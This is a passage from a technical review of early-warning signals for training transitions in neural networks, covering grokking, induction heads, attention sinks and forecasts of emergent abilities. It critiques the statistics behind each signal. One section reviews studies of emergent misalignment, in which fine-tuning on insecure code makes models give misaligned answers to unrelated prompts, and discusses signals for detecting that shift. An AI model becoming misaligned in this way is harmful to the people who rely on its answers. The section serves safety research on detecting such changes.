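The heat capacity can also rise before a saddle escape, where nothing slows down. On the plateau of the two-weight chain, the loss falls roughly in proportion to the learned strength $a$. If several examples depend on the same feature, the variance of their shared movement over a short window is proportional to $a^2$, and the heat capacity is proportional to $a^4$ once this movement exceeds the noise. When $a$ grows sevenfold, the heat capacity grows about 2,400-fold. The rise could be a useful warning, but it would not mean that a continuous transition was coming. Deep linear networks trained without weight decay learn this way, so a rise in their heat capacity is weak evidence for critical slowing down.

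Gradual learning is a more serious problem. Suppose the losses on three examples fall steadily together, each with independent noise of variance 0.01. If each loss falls by 0.1 over the window, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 0.0125, 0.01 and 0.01. If each falls by 1, they are 0.26, 0.01 and 0.01. The heat capacity is 10,000 times larger in the second case, and the participation ratio drops from almost 3 to about 1.2, although the network is still learning smoothly, only faster. Subtracting a trend from each loss would help, but the result would again depend on the smoothing. Without runs in which an ability develops gradually, the alarm threshold is hard to set.

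The signal also depends on the choice of probe examples. With 100 examples whose losses fluctuate independently with variance 1, and a window of 50 recordings, chance correlations alone produce a heat capacity of about 2. If half the examples involve the new ability and also share a fluctuation of variance 1, the heat capacity rises to about 30. If only two examples do, it rises from about 2.0 to 2.1, which is too small a change to notice. An experimenter who doesn't know which ability to expect can't be sure that a random set contains enough relevant examples.

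### Swapping the order of two gradient steps

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes a signal called the commutator defect. It requires two random batches of training data, A and B. Starting from the current weights, the experimenter takes one gradient step on A and then one on B, returns to the starting point, and repeats the two steps in the opposite order. If a step on one batch changes the gradient on the other, the two routes usually end at different weights. The defect is the distance between the end points $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$, divided by the lengths of the two steps taken from the starting point:

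$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients at the starting point. For small steps, the numerator is approximately $\eta^2\lVert H_B g_A - H_A g_B\rVert$, where $H_A$ and $H_B$ describe the curvature of the loss on each batch. Xu therefore uses the defect to measure curvature without computing $H_A$ or $H_B$.

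The defect also depends on the size of the gradients, which appear once in each term of the numerator but twice in the denominator, so it behaves like curvature divided by gradient. Suppose a network has one weight, with curvatures of 1 and 2 on the two batches and a gradient of 1 on both. The defect is then 1. If both gradients shrink to 0.1 and the curvatures stay the same, the defect is 10. Gradients become small once a network has fitted its training data, so the defect could rise because the network has finished memorising. In classification, the curvature also falls as the network fits its examples, which would partly offset this effect. Plotting the numerator and the gradients separately would show which causes the rise.

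Xu measured the defect five times at each point, with new batches each time, and took the median. The alarm goes off when this median first exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three points. Xu had used this rule in an earlier study of modular arithmetic, so it was not fitted to the two new tasks. A run counted as grokked when its test accuracy reached 98% in three consecutive evaluations.

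One of the tasks is SCAN, in which an encoder–decoder transformer with about 1.5 million parameters, trained on 2,048 examples, translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The other is Dyck, in which a transformer with about 150,000 parameters, trained on 50 strings, takes a string of brackets and outputs how many are open at each position. Xu varied the learning rate by a factor of 100 on SCAN and more than 300 on Dyck.

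Of the 13 SCAN runs, 12 grokked, and the alarm came before grokking in 11 of them. In the other, the defect never met the rule for an alarm. Of the 16 Dyck runs, 15 grokked. The paper gives the number with an earlier alarm as 15 in one place and 14 in another, but its table lists an alarm for all 15.

#### Why the lead time grows

Xu reports that the lead time $\Delta t$ follows a power law in the grokking time $t$:

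$$\Delta t = 0.149\,t^{1.18} \text{ on SCAN}, \qquad \Delta t = 0.239\,t^{1.13} \text{ on Dyck},$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.990 for SCAN and 0.908 for Dyck. Because both exponents are above 1, Xu concludes that slower runs receive proportionally more warning. At the lowest SCAN learning rate, the alarm came 97% of the way ahead, at step 3,000 of 115,000.

But the lead time is the grokking time minus the alarm time, so the two sides of the formula share most of their variation. Across the 11 SCAN runs, the grokking time ranges from 1,700 to 115,000 steps, a factor of 68, while the alarm time ranges only from 700 to 3,000. Even if the alarm came at the same step in every run, the lead time would rise with the grokking time. The fitted exponent would also exceed 1, because subtracting a constant reduces small numbers proportionally more than large ones.

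The defect contributes little to the fit. Replacing every SCAN alarm with a fixed alarm at step 1,000, which requires no measurement, gives an exponent of 1.21 and an $R^2$ of 0.985 on the same 11 runs. That fixed alarm would also have come before all 27 grokking events in the two tasks, including the one that the defect missed. The SCAN formula cannot hold beyond roughly 40,000 steps, where it gives a lead time longer than the run itself.

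The individual runs show what a forecaster would face when the alarm goes off:

| Task and learning rate | Alarm step | Grokking step |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.00005 | 1,000 | 14,500 |
| SCAN, 0.0001 | 1,000 | 7,200 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |

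Alarms tend to come later in SCAN runs that grok later, with a correlation of about 0.75 between the logarithms of the two times. However, a lower learning rate delays both, and the experimenter knows the learning rate before training starts. Among runs with the same learning rate, the alarm's timing is little help in predicting when a network will grok. On Dyck at a learning rate of 0.0001, the run with the earliest alarm grokked last. At 0.001, all three Dyck alarms came at step 200, within a few measurements of the start, while the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

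The defect might still show whether a run will grok at all. Testing this would require many runs that fit their training data but never generalise. In Xu's earlier study of modular arithmetic, the defect still grew 30- to 50-fold in such runs, compared with 10- to 1,000-fold in runs that grokked. A tenfold threshold would therefore not separate the two groups, though also requiring a defect above 20 might exclude some false alarms. On Dyck, Xu found a difference in the direction of the gap between the two end points. Shortly before grokking, the gap aligned two to three times as strongly with directions the network was using for learning as with random ones. Without weight decay, it aligned no more strongly with those directions than with random ones.

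#### Changing the defect on purpose

Xu also intervened in training to test whether the defect matters for grokking. Two interventions were meant to increase the defect, one with a single push in its direction and the other with repeated noise at right angles to the gradient. Two more suppressed movement outside the directions that an earlier run had used, either by removing the part of the gradient outside those directions or by penalizing the movement.

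| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single push | No effect | Did not grok | About 50% faster |
| Repeated noise | No effect | Faster | About 40% faster |
| Removing part of the gradient | Did not grok | Slower | About 50% slower |
| Penalty on that part | Did not grok | Did not grok | Slower |

The SCAN figures are hard to interpret. Xu reports that noise gave a 32% speed-up over the fastest unmodified run, but the stated times, 8,500 steps with noise and 9,500 without, differ by only 11%. The reported slowdown of 2.3 times should also be 3 times. Both reported figures would fit a baseline of about 12,500 steps. In the main experiment, ordinary SCAN runs at the same learning rate grokked after 6,500 to 7,200 steps, sooner than the runs that noise reportedly accelerated.

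Xu concludes that grokking requires movement outside the established directions. The suppression results fit this, but removing part of the gradient would slow many kinds of learning. These results do not show that the defect itself causes generalisation, and the interventions that increased the defect had a different effect on each task.

A related signal did not transfer between tasks. Xu measured how much of the weights' path through training lay along a single direction. This share began to fall before grokking on Dyck and modular arithmetic, but on SCAN it was still rising when the network generalised.

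### Alarms in runs that never generalise

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, counted false alarms in runs that did not grok. They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition for up to 6,000 steps. During training, they recorded the network's log-probability for the correct answer on each of 100 training examples and summarised these values by 19 quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The quantiles also reflect changes in the spread of the values, which an average loss does not.

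They then fitted a linear model to the movement of these quantiles within a short window of training. If $\xi_t$ contains the quantiles at several successive steps and $\hat\xi_t$ is the model's reconstruction, the signal is the relative error

$$\text{residual} = \left(\frac{\sum_t\lVert\xi_t-\hat\xi_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert\xi_t\rVert^2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

A large residual means that a simple linear rule no longer describes how the outputs are changing. The main alarm rule required the residual to exceed ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. Wang and colleagues chose it as a rule of thumb and did not tune it on the test runs. They tested it on new seeds, with 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not:

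| Residual needed for an alarm | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | – |

Under the main rule, four of the ten alarms were correct. An alarm therefore raised the probability of grokking only from 29%, the rate across all test runs, to 40%. The median lead time is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and detected none of the grokking runs.

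The residual does help distinguish runs that grok from runs that don't. When Wang and colleagues ranked the test runs by it, the AUC was about 0.93, so about 56 of the 60 possible pairs of one grokking and one non-grokking run were in the right order. This ranking does not require a threshold that works for new seeds, and it gives no lead time. The total size of the weights also distinguishes the two kinds of run well.

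Wang and colleagues also disturbed networks with noise during training. With weight decay set to 1, the same amount of noise pushed networks about three times as far off course when the residual was high as when it was low. A high residual therefore seems to mark periods when training is fragile, as expected near either a stability limit or a saddle point. The researchers present the residual as a way to locate transitions in the networks they studied, and explicitly not as a universal early-warning signal.

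The results also depended on what Wang and colleagues recorded. In a separate set of four grokking runs, log-probabilities triggered alarms in all four, but only two alarms came before the network generalised. The raw output scores (logits) triggered alarms in three runs, and the hidden activations in none. Wang and colleagues suggest that their method may not work well on data with so many dimensions.

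#### Controls that differ in a known setting

Another signal comes from the weight updates. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, collects about ten successive updates and calculates the strength of each independent direction in them. If the strengths are 10, 8, 2 and 1, the largest relative drop, or gap, comes after the second, so two directions dominate the recent updates. According to Xu, a network goes through a transition when this gap opens or closes. In experiments on six families of models, the gap changed before every grokking event. This happened in all 24 runs with weight decay and in 1 of 24 without it.

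The two groups differ in weight decay, which the experimenter set. Predicting grokking whenever weight decay was on would therefore match the apparent near-perfect separation in these counts. A harder and more informative test would use runs with the same settings, only some of which grok within the time limit.

*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo et al., 2023) uses oscillations of the loss early in training to predict whether a network will grok, but not when.

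### Signals that failed on new runs

The most severe tests of grokking signals are in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, which used 466 runs with modular arithmetic and MNIST images. Some runs included interventions that changed the time to grokking by a factor of up to 100. One intervention held the total size of the weights at a value where ordinary runs never generalise, which removed the usual signal for forecasts based on weight size.

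On ordinary MNIST runs with new seeds, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before generalisation, and raised no alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. When the same kind of forecaster was trained only on ordinary runs and then tested on runs with interventions, its warning time fell sharply. The interventions changed the same measurements that had helped it avoid false alarms. A simpler probe of the network's internal representations still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms in other data.

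That probe worked better when combined with a range of weight sizes derived from earlier studies of the mechanism. Under the interventions, the combination gave 12,400 steps of warning and missed none of the runs that grokked. Knowledge of the mechanism therefore remained useful in the changed runs, whereas thresholds fitted on either type of task failed on the other.

On modular arithmetic, no forecaster could keep false alarms at or below 5%. Some networks had formed most of the structure they needed but never generalised, and they showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before they grokked.

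Another signal, computed from the spectrum of the network's activity without any information about the task, initially gave 34,200 steps of warning. In a confirmation test planned in advance, it raised false alarms in new runs that did not grok. Closer analysis showed that it had mainly detected which runs had received an intervention. The heat capacity is a different spectral signal, so this failure does not rule it out.

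### Measuring progress towards a known solution

A progress measure avoids some of these problems because it tracks one solution. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer learns modular addition. The network represents numbers as angles, like hours on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Adding the angles gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, or 3 o'clock, the correct answer to 7 + 8 modulo 12. The network uses several such clocks, each turning at a different speed, or frequency.

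Nanda and colleagues then measured how far this solution had developed at earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss keeps only the contribution of the important frequencies to the network's output, and it falls as the clock solution improves. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures performance on the training data. It rises as the network relies less on memorised answers. Both measures change gradually while test accuracy still looks flat, which is direct evidence that the solution was developing during the plateau.

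These measures are better for explaining grokking than for forecasting it. The important frequencies differ between seeds, and Nanda and colleagues identified them in the finished network. A measure that tracks the weights on the relevant bits in Barak and colleagues' sparse parity task has the same limitation, because the experimenter has to know which bits are relevant. An experimenter could get around this by looking in a few finished runs for a component that always forms early, then using its appearance in new runs as a warning.

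### Forecasting induction heads from seed to seed

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* takes this approach with induction heads. An induction head needs input from another attention head that attends to the previous token. The alarm goes off when the strength of a previous-token head in the bottom layer reaches 0.10. The ability counts as present when repetition lowers the model's loss by at least 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations.

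Thirty two-layer transformers were trained on an artificial language with identical settings except for their random seeds. They acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms went off a median of 975 steps earlier, in nearly the same order as the networks acquired the ability (rank correlation 0.977). This is stronger evidence than Xu's correlation because it compares alarm time directly with transition time, and because the settings cannot account for the differences between runs.

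A threshold on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, so it detected the change as it was happening. Reporting a correlation without a lead time can therefore make a measure seem to predict a change that it only detects. Early improvements in copying also preceded the jump, but they did not predict when it would happen (a correlation of −0.03).

The researcher used 15 of the seeds to derive a rule that the transition would occur within a 300-step interval starting 825 steps after the alarm. It did so in all 15 remaining runs. The transitions were spread over 1,750 steps, so the forecast narrowed the range to about a sixth. The researcher then fixed the rule and tested it on new runs. It was correct in all 10 runs of a wider model with less repetition in its data, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

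#### Runs in which the ability cannot form

To count false alarms, the researcher created runs that could not develop induction heads. Ten used training data without repetition, and five used networks with only one layer. None triggered an alarm, but the test was easy because nothing in these runs favored a previous-token head.

A harder version used a language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. The previous-token head then formed for this purpose too, so all ten blocked runs produced false alarms. None did when the alarm also required some improvement in copying at the same evaluation where the head was detected. In the ten runs that could develop the ability, the combined alarms came in the same order as the transitions, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps. Ten blocked runs are too few to rule out a substantial false-alarm rate.

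The time between alarm and transition also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The researcher therefore replaced the fixed 300-step interval with a proportional one, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. This interval contained all five transitions in a new test at a learning rate not used before.

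The proportional rule covers more settings but is less precise. If an alarm comes at step 5,500, the rule gives an interval from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, nearly as wide as the range of all thirty runs in the original experiment. The fixed interval is much more useful for a familiar model, but the proportional one can give a rough forecast when the time scale has changed. One researcher carried out all these experiments and registered the predictions in a public code repository rather than with a third party.

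### Comparing the tests

The table compares the main signals as forecasts. A dash marks a point left unscored.

| Signal | Alarm rule fixed in advance | Runs without the change | False alarms | Timing | New runs or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral heat capacity | – | – | No rate reported | No lead time reported | Four settings |
| Commutator defect | Yes | Controls without weight decay | No rate for the rule; defect grew 30- to 50-fold in modular-arithmetic controls | Precedes grokking but does not predict when | SCAN and Dyck |
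| Gap in the weight updates | – | 24, all without weight decay | – | Precedes grokking | Six model families |
| Residual of a linear model | Yes | 12 | 6 of 12 | Lead time varies widely | Missed all grokking runs on another set of seeds |
| Spectral signal without task information | Yes, for the confirmation test | Yes | Yes, in new runs | Long initial lead time not confirmed | Failed |
| Previous-token head | Yes | Yes | None in the simple languages; 10 of 10 in the harder one | Predicts when, within a calibrated interval | Passed three tests |
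| Previous-token head plus copying | Yes | Yes | None in either type of language | Correct order of runs | Passed in the harder language |

The results in each row come from the researchers who proposed or built the signal, so they are not independent replications.

None of these signals identifies the kind of transition. Heat capacity is used as a warning signal because of critical slowing down, but it can also rise because of shared growth near a saddle point or faster gradual learning. A previous-token head can be an early sign of an induction head whether the network is leaving a saddle point or still has to cross a barrier. Restarting training from checkpoints between the warning and the transition could help distinguish these two cases.

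## Evidence from large language models

Researchers can rarely repeat or restart the training of a large language model, so most evidence about its transitions comes from checkpoints saved during a single run. Closely spaced checkpoints can show how abrupt a change is, but only for that run.

### A jump in Pythia-1.4B

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, study how a model represents text at each layer. The model stores each token as a list of numbers, its representation, which every layer updates. For each document and layer, Song and colleagues calculate

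$$u = \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr} C^2}}, \qquad d_C = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2}{\operatorname{tr} C^2}.$$

$\delta$ is the difference between the document's average representation and the average over all other documents, $C$ is the covariance of the token representations within the document, and $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A large $u$ means the document is easy to tell apart from the others. $d_C$ is the effective number of directions in which the document's tokens differ.

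Song and colleagues measured $u$ and $d_C$ on 96 long documents. In eight trained models with about 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the deeper layers all ended up in the same small region of the $(u, d_C)$ plane, which they call the working phase. In most of 156 networks with random weights, the representations drifted away from this region.

Song and colleagues then examined 19 checkpoints from one training run of Pythia-1.4B. The share of deep-layer states in the working phase rose from almost zero at step 256 to the vast majority at step 512. Inertia, their term for each layer's tendency to continue the previous layer's movement, fell to near zero over the same interval. A third measure, the rate at which the paths of different documents converge, became positive without a jump. They interpret the change as a phase transition.

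No public checkpoint exists between steps 256 and 512, so the change could have taken up to 256 steps, which is as long as all the training before it. The share of states in the working phase also depends on a boundary, so it would jump even if the documents all moved across that boundary together at a steady speed.

Song and colleagues also apply the lever rule, which gives the average property of a physical mixture from the share of each phase. They model the inertia as

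$$\alpha = \varphi\,\alpha_W + (1-\varphi)\,\alpha_D,$$

where $\varphi$ is the share of states in the working phase, and the fitted values for the two phases are $\alpha_W = -0.035$ and $\alpha_D = 0.538$. This reproduces the drop in inertia. But if $\varphi$ is near zero before the jump and high afterwards, the rule will fit almost any quantity that has one level before and another after. To show that two states coexist, the researchers would need a checkpoint at which some documents are in each state and few are in between. The "coexistence band" in their diagram is the region where separate trained and untrained networks overlap. These data therefore cannot separate a discontinuous change from a continuous one.

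The jump may be related to induction heads. Pythia-1.4B trains on about 1,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update. With these values, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads begin to form at about step 390, between the same two checkpoints as the jump. This agreement is only suggestive, because the second checkpoint comes after twice as many steps as the first. Retraining the model with several seeds and saving a checkpoint every ten steps in this interval would show whether the jump or the formation of induction heads comes first, and whether the documents split into two groups.

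### Word statistics in a small transformer

Hong and Hong place the transition in their 3.6-million-parameter model between epochs 230 and 250 of 600. They split the generated text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and divided the variance of each count by its mean. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events. The ratio for correct words started near 1 and fell below it, while the ratio for incorrect words did the opposite. They interpret this exchange as a reorganisation of the model's vocabulary.

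The exchange could simply mean that the model made fewer mistakes. Suppose each word is correct with probability $p$, independently of its neighbours. The ratio is then $1-p$ for correct words and $p$ for incorrect ones. If $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9, however quickly or slowly $p$ changes. The other main statistic, the distance of each count from a Poisson distribution, changes in the expected direction for the same reason.

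The average length of correct words also rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters in the same period, which is better evidence of a fairly fast improvement. Hong and Hong report averages over five seeds, which cannot show whether individual runs formed two clusters, so their results do not identify the kind of transition.

### Later checks on induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints during the first billion training tokens of each new model, twice as many as Olsson and colleagues had for their large models. The gap between checkpoints grew from 250,000 tokens to 100 million. The new models had 50 to 350 million parameters, and the time of onset did not depend on model size. Aoyama and colleagues' formula also fitted existing models with up to 7 billion parameters.

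Induction heads formed at about the same time whether the text contained few or many repeated word pairs, but their strength rose more steeply when there was more repetition. A shorter context made the rise less steep, and no induction heads formed with a context of 16 tokens or fewer.

Varying the context size comes closer to a physicist's experiment than a single training run does, because context size acts as a control parameter. Stopping too early probably does not explain the missing heads. For a context of 16 tokens and this experiment's batch size of 16, the formula would predict onset at about 9 million tokens, and training continued to 1 billion. A rise that gradually flattens until it vanishes looks more like a continuous transition or a crossover than a jump. However, most settings had only one seed, and the researchers did not test for hysteresis.

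The onset varied little between seeds in the six configurations that Aoyama and colleagues repeated. This fits a saddle escape better than a random crossing of a single barrier, although restarting from earlier checkpoints would test this more directly.

#### What happens around the onset

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looks for the training examples that contribute most to induction heads. Their influence was spread evenly over intervals of 100 steps, although the heads strengthened sharply. When the researchers inserted influential examples from earlier or later in training between steps 1,400 and 1,500, while the heads were forming, these worked just as well. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in that window. The sharp rise therefore does not seem to need a sudden change in the data, as one would expect whether the network was escaping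 a saddle or crossing a barrier.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) follows the onset more closely in a model with 14 million parameters, using checkpoints 100 steps apart. The attention heads that later became induction heads began to strengthen just before the losses on repeated pieces of text became more strongly correlated across sampled versions of the network. In this run, a warning based on these correlations would have come after the heads had started to form.

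#### Attention sinks

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined ten checkpoints from each of three larger models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE 1B-7B has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. Xu tracked induction heads and attention sinks, which are heads that attend mainly to the first token whatever the text contains.

The share of attention sinks rose gradually in Pythia and OLMoE but jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints in OLMo. Xu calls the jump a sharp phase transition. The two OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's training run. In Pythia, the share rose from 11% at 6.3 billion tokens to 30% at 21 billion.

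| Model | Interval (billion tokens) | Rise in share of attention sinks | Average rise per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6.3–21 | 11% to 30% | 1.3 points |
| OLMo 1B | 117–264 | 7% to 70% | 0.4 points |

Per token, the rise described as gradual in Pythia was about three times as fast, on average, as the one described as sharp in OLMo. OLMo's rise looks steeper on a logarithmic axis. It may have been faster than Pythia's at some point between checkpoints, but the checkpoints are too far apart to tell.

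The time of onset also depends on how researchers define it. Aoyama and colleagues date it from when the strongest induction head begins to strengthen, and their formula predicts onset before 1 billion tokens for a model with about 2 million tokens per update and a context of at least 1,024 tokens. OLMo 1B has updates of that size, but Xu first finds induction heads in it at 23 billion tokens, even though checkpoints at 2 and 10 billion were available. Xu counts a head only if it attends to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as to others, and this stricter threshold may explain some of the difference. In OLMoE, Xu finds the heads at the earliest available checkpoint, 20 billion tokens, which only shows that they had formed by then.

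A single head can also be a poor order parameter. Xu found that the set of induction heads that first formed overlapped with the final set by only about a third, because some early heads weakened and others joined later. A fall in one head's strength therefore does not necessarily mean the model is losing the ability.

Xu proposes the effective number of directions in which a head's output varies as a possible early signal. For every final induction head sampled, this number was already elevated at or before the first checkpoint where the head passed the threshold. A rise first seen at that same checkpoint gives no warning, and the checkpoints are so widely spaced that any real lead time would be hard to measure.

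### Distances between successive outputs

Most of these measurements require the researcher to know what to look for. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, instead compare all the text that a model might produce at neighbouring checkpoints. If $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of an output $x$ at two checkpoints, their preferred distance is equivalent to

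$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \frac{\left(P(x)-Q(x)\right)^2}{P(x)+Q(x)}.$$

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If a model can answer a prompt in only two ways, and the probability of the first answer jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 between two checkpoints, the distance is 0.64. If the probability instead rises by 0.1 at each of eight checkpoints, the distance between neighbouring checkpoints is never more than about 0.02. The distance therefore depends on how abrupt a change is relative to the spacing of the checkpoints.

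Arnold and colleagues used public checkpoints of Pythia models, spaced 1,000 training steps apart, and drew 1,536 short outputs per prompt from each checkpoint. With very short prompts such as "I" or "?", the distance peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, the output changed strongly at a single checkpoint and then returned close to what it had been. They conclude that the peaks do not mark a transition between two phases.

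To reduce the effect of such outliers, they also compared groups of six checkpoints on either side of each point. A peak remained near step 80,000, at about the time the weights of one layer changed rapidly, and they suggest that the two may be related. This version of the method cannot give a warning, because scoring any point requires checkpoints from up to 5,500 steps later.

The distance also gives little information about the kind of transition. Arnold and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and found a peak that they consider closer to a crossover. They saw a similar peak in a simple model that chose words only by their overall frequency, with no interaction between words. Another peak appeared when they used a number as the prompt and raised it from 2020 to 2021, probably because Pythia's tokeniser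 encodes 2020 as one token and 2021 as two.

For very closely spaced checkpoints, the distance is proportional to the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a distribution is to a parameter, which physicists also use to detect transitions. Arnold and colleagues did not test how the peaks during training change with system size, so their results cannot distinguish a discontinuous change from a continuous one.

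### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment can appear when a model learns to write insecure code during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested for it in 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters, using two seeds for each. The study compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Another language model scored, from 0 to 10, the answers to unrelated prompts.

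Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three other models did so with one seed. Measurement noise may explain part of this disagreement between seeds, which could look like two coexisting outcomes. Llama-3.1-70B's non-significant difference was 0.99 points, almost the same as Qwen3-235B's significant difference of 1.02. Two seeds per model are also far too few to show whether the outcomes form two clusters.

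Schreiber and Goldstein also followed the change over about 40 training steps. The paper gives a spacing of five steps between checkpoints, although the steps it lists are multiples of four. They looked for the last checkpoint without a significant difference from the secure copy:

| Model and seed | Last checkpoint without significant misalignment | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
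| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | Step 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | Step 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | Step 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | Step 12 | 75% |

In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, alignment stayed almost unchanged until step 8 and then worsened sharply. The measured onset still depends on the threshold for statistical significance, since even a steady drift would cross it at some checkpoint. With only about eight checkpoints, the run is enough to show a fairly late and sometimes rapid change, but not to determine whether the change was discontinuous or continuous.

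Because of this delay, stopping early would have preserved most of the benefit of training. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task at the last safe checkpoint. However, progress on the task would be a poor predictor of misalignment. If the other 17 runs also learned the task, a warning triggered near completion would be correct in at most 7 of the 24 runs.

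Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch that divides the change in a model's behaviour during fine-tuning into phases. Alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona. A distance between complete outputs could therefore peak well before harmful behaviour appears, or fail to reflect it because other changes are much larger. They also cite a method by Fierro and Roger that compares weight updates with a misalignment direction. It can detect a shift towards misalignment without testing the model's answers, but the direction must be known first, and the evidence comes only from 7-billion-parameter models.

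Hennick and Corlouer's heat capacity is another proposed signal for emergent misalignment. Any such signal has to distinguish a change in the network from a change in its training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports gradient sizes for Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, as it was trained on risky financial data, then safe data, then risky data again. The gradients spiked at about steps 700 and 1,400, exactly when the data changed. A signal based on gradient size would have indicated a transition both times, whether or not the model's behaviour underwent one.

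### Forecasting from fine-tuned smaller models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) forecast, without looking for instability, when a language model will first perform better than chance on a task with only a few examples in its prompt. Models too weak to do this can often learn the task through fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning data allows even weaker models to learn it.

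The method has four steps:

1. Take checkpoints from a smaller model that still performs at chance with a few examples.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on different amounts of data for the task.
3. For each amount of data, estimate the pretraining loss below which the fine-tuned models start to improve.
4. Extrapolate this threshold down to the number of examples that a prompt contains.

Snell and colleagues describe performance by a flat line with a bend:

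$$\text{performance} = A\max\big(E(D)-L,\,0\big)+B.$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, $B$ is the starting level and $A$ is the slope after the bend. The bend is at $E(D) = k(\log D)^a + C$, where $k$, $a$ and $C$ are fitted together with $A$ and $B$.

In an invented example with $a = 1$, the bend lies at a loss of 2.10 with 4,000 examples, 2.05 with 1,000 and 2.00 with 250. Each fourfold reduction in data lowers this threshold by 0.05, so at five examples it would be about 1.86. The researchers would then expect the ability to appear in ordinary prompting once pretraining brings the loss below that value.

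They tested the method on OpenLLaMA models, using checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version to make forecasts and the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters to check them. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the actual threshold. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early a successful forecast was possible:

| Task | Compute at which the ability appears, relative to the strongest model needed for the forecast |
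|---|---|
| MMLU (academic questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

These ranges may be somewhat optimistic. Snell and colleagues already knew that the larger models could do all four tasks, and they compared different formulas for the threshold on those same tasks. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though forecasts with more and with fewer checkpoints succeeded. Three of the smaller model's checkpoints were already slightly past the threshold, although their accuracy was below 3%.

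Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check. All versions of LLaMA 2, including the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved less than 0.2% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Reaching that size would lower the loss by only about another 0.15 nats, so at this scale an error of 0.1 nats could change the forecast size by a large factor.

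The formula assumes performance rises from its starting level without a jump, like the order parameter in a continuous transition. Snell and colleagues chose this shape because the bend gives a clear point of onset, so a good fit is weak evidence for a continuous transition. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the network or only brings out an ability the network already has.

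### From pretraining loss to task scores

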